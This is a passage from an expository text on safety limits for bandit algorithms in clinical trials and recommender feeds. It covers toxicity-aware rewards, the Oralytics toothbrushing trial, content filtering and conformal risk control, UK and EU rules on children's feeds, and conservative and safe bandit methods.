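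That comparison probably understates what an algorithm can do by choosing differently. The simulated algorithm could introduce the content aggressively, moderately or conservatively but, unlike a real recommender, could not leave it out. Permanent marks also penalize content for false alarms. Hiremath therefore offers a version in which the marks fade, but then replay can eventually return. A mark loses half its strength in about 690 steps at the slowest suggested rate and in 14 steps at the fastest.

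### Toxicity and slow outcomes in trials

A trial that allocates patients by efficacy alone can assign more of them to the more toxic treatment. In the earlier simulation of 200 patients, Thompson sampling gave the more effective treatment to about 148 of them on average, which produced five more successes than equal randomization. Suppose that this treatment causes severe side effects in 30% of patients and the other in 10%. Thompson sampling then also produces nine or ten more cases of severe side effects. If one such case outweighs half a success, patients are worse off overall than under equal randomization.

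The Michigan ECMO trial updated its urn based only on survival, so it would have added the same ball for a baby who survived with a brain haemorrhage as for one who survived healthy.

Trialists can leave toxicity out of the reward and handle it by restricting which treatments the algorithm may choose. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) notes that when a treatment such as a drug may have side effects, the patient's current condition limits the algorithm's options. This protects a patient for whom a drug is clearly unsafe. But if two drugs are both permitted and one is more toxic, the algorithm will still ignore the difference in toxicity.

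Slow outcomes add to the problem. A trial that enrols five patients a week and waits 56 days for each result will, after the first eight weeks, have about 40 patients awaiting results. Early results can also be misleading if failures and successes appear at different speeds. Suppose 40% of patients fail on either treatment, within a week on A but only after seven weeks on B. If staff enter failures immediately and successes on day 56, A will look worse during enrolment and the algorithm will assign more patients to B. Counting only patients who have reached day 56 removes this distortion, but the algorithm then works from older data.

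Another option is to use intermediate measures. The algorithm in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) replaces the observed reward with a prediction based on a short-term outcome and the user's engagement. The prediction varies less from one occasion to the next than the observed reward does. However, intermediate measures may miss the harm. A drug that shrinks tumours but damages the heart would score well if tumour size were the only early measure.

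### A toothbrushing app with harm in the reward

Oralytics is an app that prompts people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Its designers tried to account for a delayed harm in the reward. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* that the trial enrolled 79 patients from Los Angeles dental clinics between September 2023 and July 2024. Each took part for 70 days. Twice a day, a contextual form of Thompson sampling decided whether to send a prompt before the participant's usual brushing time.

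The harm was that too many prompts might annoy people, who would then stop responding. An ordinary bandit algorithm ignores such effects, because it treats each decision as if it had no influence on later ones. More complex algorithms can estimate the influence, but 140 decisions per participant provided too little data. The designers therefore wrote an estimate of the future harm into the reward. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define the reward as brushing quality minus a cost:

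$$R = Q - C, \qquad Q = \min(B - P,\ 180).$$

Here $B$ is the brushing time in seconds and $P$ is the time spent pressing too hard. The cap of 180 avoids rewarding excessive brushing. The cost is zero if the app sends no prompt. If it sends one, the cost is

$$C = \xi_1\,\mathbf{1}[\bar B > 111]\,\mathbf{1}[\bar A > 0.5] + \xi_2\,\mathbf{1}[\bar A > 0.8],$$

where $\bar B$ is the participant's average brushing quality over the past week, $\bar A$ is the share of recent occasions on which they got a prompt, and both averages give recent sessions more weight. Each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The first cost applies to people who already brush well and have had prompts more than half the time, and the second to anyone who has had them more than 80% of the time.

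The trial used $\xi_1 = 80$ and $\xi_2 = 40$. Suppose a participant has averaged 115 seconds and received prompts 60% of the time. They would brush for 125 seconds with another prompt and 110 without one. The reward is 125 − 80 = 45 with the prompt and 110 without it, which strongly favors sending no prompt. A prompt would have to add more than 80 seconds to raise the reward, although the average score in an earlier study was only 63. The penalty would therefore nearly rule out prompts, but a rule kept the chance of a prompt at 20% or more.

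Brushing quality is itself a proxy, since two minutes spent on the front teeth score as well as two minutes of thorough brushing. The designers considered measuring how evenly people brushed the different parts of the mouth, but the sensors captured this in only about 82% of pilot sessions.

The algorithm also worked partly from old data. *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the algorithm updated its model once a week and that a phone received new decisions only when the participant opened the app. If someone stopped opening it, the app spent two weeks following a schedule based on their last known brushing record. After that, the schedule sent prompts with a fixed probability of one half, whether or not the person was already tired of them.

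### Who set the cost, and what if it was wrong

The scientific team, which included dental and behavioural researchers, set the cost before the trial, with little direct evidence.

| Part of the cost | Basis |
|---|---|
| Threshold of 111 seconds | Median brushing time in a study of 32 people |
| Thresholds of 50% and 80% | Expert judgement |
| Costs of 100 and 100 (2022 plan) | Simulations based on 13 people who had received no prompts |
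| Costs of 80 and 40 (final) | Simulations based on 31 people who had received no prompts, and a pilot with nine who had |

In the 2022 simulations, having no penalty at all gave the worst results in every setting. This is weaker evidence for a penalty than it seems, because the simulations were set up in a way that made one almost certain to help. The data included no prompts, so the designers had to assume how people would respond to them, and they made the simulated participants lose interest under the same two conditions that trigger the penalty. The best penalty size depended on how much interest the participants lost. When each loss was small, the best value for the first penalty was zero.

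In the pilot, however, participants who had recently received more prompts tended to brush for longer, which suggested that no penalty was necessary. But the same data implied that a prompt immediately made people brush worse, a result that Trella and colleagues call "nonsensical". They did not fully trust either finding and reduced the penalties to values that still did well in simulation.

That was a reasonable response to noisy data from nine people, but the decision then rested mainly on the team's beliefs. The team had also built one of those beliefs into the simulations, that a prompt cannot worsen the next brushing session, so the simulations could not have shown if prompts immediately put some people off.

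If the reward's penalty for sending a prompt is too low, people get too many prompts and may drop out. In simulations of a different messaging system, described in *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States* (2025), plain Thompson sampling kept sending messages when participants were unable to walk, and in some settings they became much more habituated to the messages as a result. If the penalty is too high, people miss prompts that would have helped. In the Oralytics team's 2024 simulations, the best and worst penalty settings differed by only about one to three seconds of brushing per session. A cancer trial that used equally thin evidence to weigh toxicity against tumour response could do much more harm.

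The trial's results give some support to the idea behind the cost. Trella and colleagues found evidence that the algorithm had learned to favour evening prompts for people who brushed poorly and had received few prompts. It had also learned that morning prompts were ineffective for people who already brushed well, had received several prompts and had used the app the day before. But every participant had the same cost formula, so the trial cannot show whether 80 and 40 were the right amounts. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign participants different costs.

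## Reviewing and filtering the options before release

Reviewing options before release can keep a harmful one from reaching anyone, because a bandit algorithm can select only from its candidate pool, however much it explores. A penalty in the reward, by contrast, takes effect only after an option has harmed someone and the system has recorded the harm. Review protects people best when the pool is small and reviewers can see the danger by examining the option itself.

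### Who checks the options

One of the best-known early tests of bandit algorithms used a pool of news articles that human editors had already checked. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) describes the main news panel on Yahoo's front page, where editors refreshed the pool every hour. According to *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010), the pool held about 20 articles at any moment. The data for comparing algorithms came from about 40 million events in which the site had picked an article from this pool at random. Even with random selection, the most extreme form of exploration, the panel could not show those visitors an article that the editors had kept out.

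Newsrooms can still have editors judge whether a story is accurate, lawful and fit for the front page, and let the algorithm decide which readers see it. But even if Yahoo's editors had replaced the whole pool every hour, they would have approved only 480 articles a day, while TikTok's users post about 70,000 times as many videos.

On platforms of that size, software has to make the first check. A *classifier*, a model trained on examples that people have labelled, estimates the probability that a new video breaks a rule. The platform can block videos above a certain probability, send uncertain ones to human moderators and let the rest through. Age ratings let the platform keep a video available to adults while hiding it from younger accounts, but they fail whenever the platform is wrong about a user's age.

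Clinical trials spread the checks over several years. Laboratory and animal studies come first, followed by small trials to find a tolerable dose. An ethics committee then reads the protocol and judges whether the likely benefits justify the risks and whether patients will understand what they are agreeing to. Eligibility rules exclude patients for whom a treatment is too dangerous, and dose limits restrict what the algorithm can choose for everyone else.

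These checks also let some dangerous options through. In a common design for early cancer trials, known as "3+3", three patients get a dose, which passes if none of them has severe side effects. If one does, three more patients get it, and it passes if none of those three does. Investigators usually want no more than about a third of patients to have severe side effects. A dose that causes them in 40% of patients still passes with probability

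$$0.6^3 + 3(0.4)(0.6^2)\times 0.6^3 \approx 0.31.$$

Rare side effects are even easier to miss. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 100, a study of 60 patients has a 55% chance of including no case.

### Why a low miss rate does not limit exposure

Suppose a platform has 10,000 items, of which 100 are unsuitable. Its filter catches 95 of the unsuitable items and wrongly removes 2% of the suitable ones.

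| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Removed | 198 | 95 | 293 |
| Left in the pool | 9,702 | 5 | 9,707 |

Review misses five of the 100 unsuitable items, a miss rate of 5%, and about one in 1,900 of the remaining items is unsuitable. Neither figure reflects how often the missed items are shown. If the algorithm gives every item 1,000 trial showings, the five missed items produce 5,000 exposures. The algorithm then favours whichever item drew the most clicks. If that is one of the five, and it gets 5% of the next ten million showings, it adds another 500,000 exposures.

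The total exposure is

$$E = \sum_{i \in M} N_i,$$

where $M$ is the set of missed items and $N_i$ is the number of times the algorithm shows item $i$. Reviewers affect which items are in $M$, but the algorithm sets $N_i$ according to clicks that nobody has yet made when the review takes place. A low miss rate per item therefore does not bound exposure. If the filter missed one item instead of five, and that item became the favourite, total exposure would fall only from 505,000 to 501,000. A better filter makes such an event less likely but hardly reduces its size.

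If clicks were unrelated to suitability, the chance that the favourite is one of the five missed items would be about one in 1,900. TikTok's 34 million daily uploads would fill 3,400 pools of this size, so at that rate nearly two pools a day, on average, would have an unsuitable favourite.

There is little reason to expect unsuitable videos to be unpopular. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) analysed a month of viewing on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, and found that the videos users reported held their attention about as well as those they did not.

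A stricter filter can also remove more suitable items. Suppose it catches 99 of the 100 unsuitable items but wrongly removes 10% of the suitable ones. It then catches four more unsuitable items but also removes 792 more suitable ones. This may well be worthwhile for a children's feed, since almost 9,000 suitable items remain, but the creators of the 792 lose their audience even though their items were suitable.

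Human reviewers could correct the wrong removals more easily than the misses. The original filter would remove about a million of 34 million daily uploads. At one minute each, checking all the removals would take about 2,100 people working eight-hour days. Finding the 17,000 unsuitable videos that got through would mean checking the other 33 million, which would take nearly 69,000 people.

Reviewing items again once they become popular is more practical. If one video in 100 reaches 10,000 showings, checking those videos would take about 690 people. This limits exposure only if the system also stops showing a video at that point until someone has checked it, which is a limit on the algorithm and not part of the filter. The second check may also fail for the same reason as the first, for example if the harmful message is in slang that neither the software nor the reviewers understand.

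A clinical trial's small size limits how many people a harmful treatment can reach. If a treatment has a side effect that harms one patient in 100 and earlier studies missed it, a trial of 200 patients will cause two cases on average, even if every patient gets that treatment. A recommender has no comparable limit on how many people it exposes unless its designers add one.

### What reviewers cannot see in a single item

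Some items, such as videos about fasting, are unsuitable only for certain people, but a reviewer has to approve or reject them for everyone in an age group. In a trial, staff can check a patient's medical records before the algorithm chooses a treatment, but a platform has no such records for most users.

A sequence of items can also cause harm even when each item is acceptable. In November 2026 the European Commission accused TikTok of drawing users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" trend. Officials argued that such videos can seem harmless one at a time but do damage when a vulnerable person sees hundreds of them.

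A filter that checks each video separately cannot prevent this, because it treats the three-hundredth dieting video exactly like the first. To deal with repetition, a platform has to look at the whole feed. TikTok has what it calls "dispersion" techniques for varying what people see, but the Commission considers them ineffective.

Martin also describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, that covered the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after watching many videos about sadness and suicide. Nasca was in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A control group is a good way to test a safeguard, but in medicine researchers would normally need informed consent, and a monitoring committee could end the comparison early.

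An item can also become unsuitable after its review. An uploader may edit a caption, or people may post hostile comments under an innocent video of a child. A news report can be accurate at noon and wrong by evening, which is one reason to refresh a pool every hour. In a trial, a treatment that was safe in earlier studies may interact badly with a drug that hospitals have since started to use.

Regulators have begun to address sudden changes of this kind. A draft version of the *Protection of Children Code of Practice for user-to-user services*, from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, adds two measures on crisis response, one of which is a dedicated channel for law enforcement. The two measures are not yet in force and would apply to certain services with a risk of abusive, hateful or violent content.

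### Choosing a threshold with conformal risk control

A filter can take the user into account by scoring each user-item pair. The platform must then set a minimum score for showing an item. *Conformal risk control* is a statistical method for choosing that threshold so that, on average, the share of bad items stays below a chosen limit. De Toni and colleagues apply it to videos that users flag as unwanted.

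The method works in four steps.

1. The platform chooses a limit $\alpha$, such as 1% of recommended videos.

2. A trained model gives every video a score for each user. The filter removes videos that score below a threshold $\lambda$, and the recommender fills the user's list with the best of what remains.

3. The platform sets aside records from $n$ users that the model did not learn from. For each possible threshold, it works out what share of each user's list that user flagged. The average of these shares is $\hat R(\lambda)$.

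4. The platform picks the lowest threshold that satisfies the limit with a small safety margin:

$$\hat\lambda = \min\left\{\lambda : \frac{n\,\hat R(\lambda) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\}.$$

The 1 added in the numerator is a safety margin for the worst possible next user, who would flag everything in the list. With 999 calibration users and a limit of 1%, the average in the records must be no higher than about 0.9%. With 99 users, it must be zero. With 50, no threshold satisfies the formula, because the margin alone is 1/51, or almost 2%.

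The guarantee is that, for a new user, the expected share of unwanted videos is at most $\alpha$:

$$\mathbb{E}[R(\hat\lambda)] \le \alpha.$$

The proof starts with a hypothetical case in which the platform already has the new user's record. The platform could then choose the lowest threshold at which the average share of unwanted videos over all $n+1$ users is within the limit. If the new user is no different in kind from the others, that user's expected share at this threshold is also within the limit. The real threshold is at least as strict, because its formula uses the worst possible share for the new user, and a stricter threshold cannot increase the share of unwanted videos.

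Simple filtering can violate the assumption that a stricter threshold never raises the share of unwanted videos. Suppose a list has four videos, and the user would flag only the one with the highest score. The unwanted share is 25%. If a stricter threshold removes the other three videos, the share rises to 100%. De Toni and colleagues note that a platform can repair this by assigning each threshold the highest risk found at any stricter one. In this example, the repaired method would have to remove all four videos to meet a limit of 10%.

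#### What the guarantee leaves open

A limit on unwanted videos' share of all showings is more useful than a low miss rate, because it is based on what people see. An unsuitable video that made up 5% of showings would break a 1% limit, provided users flagged it. But a 1% limit still allows 100,000 unwanted showings out of ten million.

The limit also holds only on average. A platform meets a 1% limit if every user gets one unwanted video in every 100, but also if one user in 100 gets nothing but unwanted videos and everyone else gets none. The platform could therefore meet the guarantee while filling a vulnerable minority's feeds with unwanted videos.

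The method's most serious weakness is that it counts flags, and people rarely flag videos. In the Kuaishou data, about 29% of users gave any negative feedback during the month. De Toni and colleagues studied only those users, and 60% of them reported fewer than one video in 1,000. If users flag one in ten of the videos that upset them, a 1% limit on flagged videos allows 10% of the feed to be upsetting. A teenager who keeps watching videos about extreme dieting may not flag any of them.

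#### What happened on the Kuaishou data

De Toni and colleagues tested the method on more than three million recorded interactions between 5,657 users and 117,695 videos. They tried four scoring models and repeated the tests ten times. With each model, the measured reduction in unwanted videos was at least as large as the target.

Removing videos without replacing them left some lists short and made the rankings much worse. Filling the gaps with videos that the user had already seen and not flagged produced better rankings, although both methods left out videos that users might have liked. The only way to remove all unwanted content was to remove or replace the entire list.

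Videos a user had already seen were not always safe replacements. In 0.11% of repeat viewings, the user reported a video they had not reported the first time. This was enough to break the guarantee when the system reused any unflagged video, but the guarantee held again when it reused only videos the user had spent some time watching. The method therefore helps new users least, because they have no such videos.

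The users who reported the most also disproportionately affected the threshold, which was stricter than necessary for everyone else. De Toni and colleagues suggest calibrating a separate threshold for each user who has given enough feedback. That would suit frequent reporters, but not the many users who rarely report.

#### Why shifting data can break it

The guarantee holds only if future users and their feeds are like the calibration records, as if the platform had drawn both at random from the same group. If a new trend fills the pool with unwanted videos that the model scores highly, the old threshold will let them through, and the formula won't detect the change.

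If the change affects at most a fraction $d$ of users, the average unwanted share can rise to at most $\alpha + d$, since no list can be more than 100% unwanted. With a 1% limit, a change that affects 5% of users could therefore raise the average unwanted share to as much as 6%.

Such changes can happen quickly. *Learning Contextual Bandits in a Non-stationary Environment* (2018) examined more than 45 million visits to Yahoo's news panel over ten days in May 2009 and confirmed that users' interests changed during that time. An algorithm designed to detect these changes gave better recommendations than the other algorithms tested.

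A bandit algorithm also causes shifts itself. It changes what people see after every update, and exploration favours new items, whose scores are little more than guesses. The Kuaishou tests did not capture these shifts, because they split one month of records at random into training, calibration and test sets, which made the calibration and test data almost certain to be alike. A harder test would calibrate on one month and measure the results in the next, with the recommender still learning.

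Platforms can recalibrate regularly, as De Toni and colleagues recommend. But each recalibration needs new flags, so some users have to see the unwanted videos first. This makes the method a reasonable way to reduce annoying recommendations, but a poor main defence against content that could seriously harm a child.

### What UK law requires of children's feeds

The UK's Online Safety Act requires services to protect children from harmful content, and Ofcom's code describes measures they can use to do so. The code came into force on 25 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications implements Protection of Children Code of Practice*. A service that follows the code counts as complying with the duties the code covers. A service can use other measures instead, but must keep a record of how they meet those duties.

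The strictest rule for feeds covers pornography and harmful content about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. If a service allows children, uses a recommender and has a medium or high risk of such content, it should keep anything that the available information suggests *might* belong in these categories out of children's feeds. The item can return if moderators review it and find that it doesn't belong. *Online platforms can expect focus on algorithms under UK child safety codes* (Figueiredo, 2025) reports that a senior Ofcom official called for this more "precautionary" approach. The approach wrongly removes more items in order to miss fewer harmful ones, although the code sets no maximum miss rate.

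For other harmful material, such as violent or hateful content and dangerous challenges, the service can either exclude an item or give it low prominence. Low prominence still allows trial showings. In the earlier example, 1,000 showings per item would be a tiny part of the feed but would add up to 5,000 exposures.

Large services with a medium or high risk of at least two kinds of harmful content should also let children give negative feedback on a video. The service should then keep that video out of the child's feed and show fewer similar ones. Kuaishou's feed in 2022 would not have met this requirement, since about 8% of the users De Toni and colleagues studied saw a video again after reporting it.

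All these measures apply to every UK user whom the service has not confirmed as an adult through "highly effective" age checks, so a service that cannot tell adults from children should give everyone the protected feed. Children then cannot avoid the measures by giving a false birth date, as they can with ordinary age ratings.

The Act is weaker on harmful sequences. According to Ofcom's code, the duty to keep harmful content from children covers only content whose risk comes from its nature "rather than the fact of its dissemination". A separate duty to manage risks to children does not have this limit, and Ofcom warned in 2024 about the cumulative effect of harmful content in personalised feeds. Still, the rules for feeds mostly concern how single items are classified, so a long run of individually acceptable dieting videos could satisfy them.

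Ofcom's recent enforcement has focused on age checks and risk assessments. In July 2026 it began investigating TikTok, which infers users' ages partly from their behaviour. La Télé's *Londres ouvre une enquête sur TikTok pour protection des enfants* (2026) reports that Ofcom told companies using this method to adopt a better one without delay or prove that theirs is highly effective. TikTok replied that it was confident it met its obligations. The maximum penalty is £18 million or 10% of revenue, according to *TikTok’s child safety measures* (2026).

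In October, Ofcom began to examine whether Meta had properly assessed the risks to children and from illegal content (Ofcom, *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties*, 2026). A month earlier, it had fined a pornography provider £730,000, nearly all of it for having no age checks, in a case that did not involve a recommender's feed (Ofcom, 2026).

Ofcom also has trouble acting quickly. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, explained in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that the regulator needs a court order to block a service or cut off its income. It can start this process only while a breach continues, and it finds it hard to collect fines from foreign companies with no assets in the UK. These limits matter less for a company such as TikTok or Meta than for a small site abroad. But even a fast regulator would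 struggle to keep up with a recommender that can spread a new video to a million people within a day.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act is broader. It requires platforms open to minors to take appropriate and proportionate measures to keep them safe, and the largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks that their recommenders create. The Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines on minors advise platforms to reduce children's exposure to harmful content and rabbit holes, and to give more weight to what children say they want to see than to their viewing behaviour.

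The November 2026 case against TikTok applies the Act to the feed as a whole. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission objects that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the algorithm recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Exploitation is designed to produce this pattern. Officials told reporters that, to their knowledge, no regulator anywhere had taken such action before.

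Martin reports that investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They concluded that TikTok had identified some of the risks but had not analysed them properly or adopted suitable safeguards. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and pressing "not interested" stopped working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly ask for instead of signals such as viewing time.

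The findings are preliminary, and TikTok has called them "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its global annual revenue. Investigators have kept their testing methods secret so that platforms cannot tailor their systems to the tests, but this also prevents outside researchers from checking the results.

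The Commission had already made two other sets of findings against TikTok in 2026, one in February over addictive design and one in July over the privacy of children's accounts. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports that the Commission also found against Instagram and Facebook in July, over features including endless scrolling and personalised recommendations.

In September the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children. The ban's effect would depend largely on the word "solely". A feed that gave 95% of its weight to viewing time and 5% to a child's stated interests might comply but could still recommend mostly dieting videos to a child who kept watching them.

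## Safety limits built into the algorithm

A pre-release filter removes options but does not control how often the algorithm chooses those that remain. Designers can build limits on this into the algorithm. The simplest limits keep the allocation probabilities from changing too much or too early. More ambitious ones set a minimum for the results, either in total or for each person.

### Limits on the allocation probabilities

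Three of these limits have already come up: a *burn-in* with even odds at the start, *clipping* of the assignment probabilities to a range such as 0.1 to 0.9, and Thall and Wathen's *power transformation*, which damps Thompson sampling by raising its assignment probabilities to a power $\tau$ and rescaling them to sum to 1. Trialists can fix $\tau$ at 1/2 or let it grow during the trial, for example as $i/(2n)$ after $i$ of $n$ patients.

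The table applies each limit to two situations in a trial of 200 patients. In the first, the trial is halfway through and Thompson sampling would give the next patient one of the treatments with probability 0.95. The second is the unlucky start described earlier, where the better treatment had failed in all three patients who received it and the probability of assigning it to the next patient had dropped to 0.07.

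| Limit | 0.95, after 100 patients | 0.07, after 6 patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Burn-in of 50 patients | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Clipping at 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Power of 1/2 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Growing power | 0.68 | 0.49 |

A burn-in would also have turned 0.95 into 0.50 if that figure had come up among the first 50 patients.

Clipping hardly helps when the better treatment has an unlucky start. Raising its assignment probability from 0.07 to 0.10 shortens the average wait for its next patient only from 14 patients to ten. The burn-in works much better here, but it may only postpone the problem. With success rates of 0.25 and 0.35 and 25 patients on each treatment, the worse treatment is still ahead in roughly one trial in six. The power transformation sets no firm limit on the assignment probabilities, since a power of 1/2 lowers a probability of 0.999 only to 0.97.

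Clipping sets a minimum probability of assigning each option. With a minimum of 0.1 and a burn-in of 50 patients, each treatment gets at least 15 of the remaining 150 patients on average, so the trial keeps collecting results on both. But the same rule forces the trial to keep assigning patients to a treatment that is clearly worse. On a platform with a million users and two options, a minimum of 0.1 gives the worse option to at least 100,000 people, compared with about 600 for a good algorithm without clipping. Clipping therefore lets the algorithm correct a mistake, but somebody still has to remove an option that turns out to be harmful.

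### Allowing for no difference

Pawel and Held object that these adjustments are ad hoc. A probability clipped to 0.90 no longer reflects the strength of the evidence, because the original probability could have been 0.91 or 0.999. Their alternative adds the possibility that the treatments are equally good, which Thompson sampling leaves out.

The method gives a probability to each of three hypotheses: the new treatment is better ($H_+$), equal ($H_0$) or worse ($H_-$). If investigators knew it was better, they would give it to the next patient with probability 1. If they knew it was worse, they would use probability 0, and if they knew the treatments were equal, they could toss a coin. Since they don't know, they average the three answers, weighting each by its probability given the data $y$:

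$$\pi = 1\cdot P(H_+\mid y) + \tfrac12\cdot P(H_0\mid y) + 0\cdot P(H_-\mid y).$$

In Pawel and Held's example, the new treatment has probability 0.2 of being better, 0.5 of being equal and 0.3 of being worse, so $\pi = 0.2 + 0.5/2 = 0.45$. Thompson sampling would leave out the hypothesis that the treatments are equal and split the allocation 0.2 to 0.3, which gives the new treatment 0.40.

The pull towards even odds weakens as evidence of a difference builds up. In the earlier example, 3 of 10 patients recovered on treatment A and 5 of 10 on B. With uniform priors, these results are 1.38 times as probable if the treatments share one recovery rate as if each has its own. If investigators start with a probability of 0.5 that the treatments are equal, that probability rises to 0.58, and B's allocation probability is 0.63, compared with 0.81 under Thompson sampling. With ten times as many patients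 and the same observed recovery rates, B's allocation probability rises to 0.96.

Pawel and Held also reanalysed the Michigan ECMO trial. If investigators rule out from the start that the two treatments are equally effective, the final probability that ECMO was better is 0.99. If they instead give equal effectiveness a starting probability of 0.5, the final probability that ECMO was better is 0.86, and by the formula above the next baby would still have had about an 8% chance of conventional treatment. Pawel and Held conclude that stopping made sense only for someone who already thought ECMO likely made a difference.

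With only 12 babies, the choice of statistical model also mattered. A version of the method that approximates the data with a bell curve gave notably different odds from the exact version. It even lowered ECMO's probability slightly after the first baby survived, because it applies a correction when a group has no deaths or no survivors.

In most of the simulations, a starting probability of 0.75 that the treatments were equally effective gave results similar to Thompson sampling with both clipping and the growing power. Both approaches reduced bias, type I error and the risk of a large imbalance towards the worse treatment. Patients had fewer successes than under plain Thompson sampling, but usually more than under equal randomization. In most settings, the 95% confidence intervals missed the true difference more than 5% of the time, so trials that use the method still need a suitable analysis.

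Pawel and Held's method behaves better in the long run. They prove that, when the treatments are equal and outcomes are normally distributed, the odds of assignment return to even. When one treatment is better, the probability of assigning patients to it can approach 1, which clipping prevents. But the guarantee depends on the model and the prior. With normally distributed outcomes, an infinitely vague prior for the size of the difference makes it certain that the treatments are equal, whatever the data, so the trial never adapts. Pawel and Held have not yet tested the method under time trends, which could push the odds away from even.

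### A minimum for the total reward

Unlike all these rules, which limit only how the odds move, *conservative bandits* set a minimum for the results. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a hypothetical company that wants to try new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. Its current website is the *baseline policy*, an established way of making choices, with results the company knows and accepts.

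The total expected reward must stay above a fraction $1-\alpha$ of what the baseline would have earned. The surplus over that minimum is the budget:

$$Z_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{I_s} - (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every } t,$$

where $\mu_{I_s}$ is the average reward of the option that person $s$ gets, and $\mu_0$ is the baseline's.

Suppose the baseline succeeds half the time and $\alpha$ is 0.1, so the minimum is 0.45 per person. Each person who gets the baseline adds 0.05 to the budget. An untested option might never succeed, so trying it once could reduce the budget by 0.45. The algorithm therefore has to give nine people the baseline before it can try the new option on the tenth person. It follows a UCB rule unless UCB's choice could make the budget negative in the worst plausible case, in which case it uses the baseline.

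Wu and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the total reward stays above the minimum throughout. The proof assumes that each option's average reward stays constant. The basic version of the algorithm also requires the baseline's average reward to be known, but another version learns it as it runs.

The weakness of this limit is that it applies only to the total, which can stay above the baseline while some users are harmed. Suppose 10,000 people use a service, the baseline succeeds for half of them, and a new policy works for most users but fails a minority.

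| Group | Users | Successes, baseline | Successes, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9,000 | 4,500 | 5,040 |
| Minority | 1,000 | 500 | 50 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,090 |

The new policy scores far above the required 4,500 and also beats the baseline, although the minority has lost nine-tenths of its successes. The rule would also accept a policy that left the majority's results unchanged and never succeeded for anyone in the minority.

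The budget can also allow a long run of bad results. After 10,000 people on the baseline, it stands at 500, enough to give the next 1,111 people an option that never works. A sensible algorithm would detect the failure long before then, but the limit itself would not prevent the run.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the method to systems that use information about each person. That information can improve choices for a minority, but the limit still applies to the total across all users. The paper also notes that records from a baseline policy may be informative only about the kinds of options that policy chose.

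### A minimum for every choice

A stricter rule applies the limit to each choice separately, so a good result for one person cannot offset a bad one for another. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses this rule, requiring every choice to achieve at least a set fraction of the baseline's reward.

*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) shows how an algorithm can still explore under such a rule. The algorithm starts with one option known to be safe and mixes in a little of a random alternative. In the paper's simulation, the safe option had an average reward of 2.24, and no choice could fall below 80% of that. The algorithm could explore by combining 77.6% of the safe option with 22.4% of a random alternative, which stays above the limit even if the alternative is as bad as the model allows. As results came in, it identified more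 safe options and could explore around those.

The algorithm kept every choice above the limit in all 250 runs. An algorithm that limited only the total learned faster at first but broke the per-choice limit early on.

Blending makes sense for a mixture of treatments, as in Khezeli and Bitar's medical example, but a recommender can't blend videos. The method also assumes that a blend's effect is the weighted sum of the effects of its components. Two drugs that are each safe alone but dangerous together would violate that assumption, and the safety guarantee would no longer hold.

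#### Average harm and actual harm

Khezeli and Bitar's rule limits the expected result of each choice, which leaves room for severe individual outcomes. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, limit the harm that actually occurs. In their model, a higher dose raises both the average toxicity and its variation between patients. A dose is allowed if

$$g\,\Bigl(m + \kappa\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\Bigr) \le \text{limit},$$

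where $g$ is the strength of the dose's effect on a scale from 0 to 1, $m$ is the expected toxicity at full strength for this patient, $\kappa$ bounds the variation, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of exceeding the limit.

Suppose $m$ is 2, $\kappa$ is 1 and the limit is 2. A rule about average toxicity would allow the full dose, and about half of such patients would then exceed the limit if the variation were symmetric. With $\delta$ at 5%, the rule above allows a strength of only $2/(2+2.45)$, or about 0.45. In experiments by Dragazis and Pacchiano, their method broke the limit much less often than methods that control the average.

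If each patient has a 5% chance of exceeding the safety limit, an average of ten patients will still exceed it in a trial of 200. The method also requires a known dose-response curve that is the same for everyone, and known bounds on the other quantities. It needs no tested starting dose because it treats a dose of zero as safe. A zero dose avoids the drug's toxicity, but it leaves the patient in danger from untreated cancer.

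### Toxicity limits in dose-finding trials

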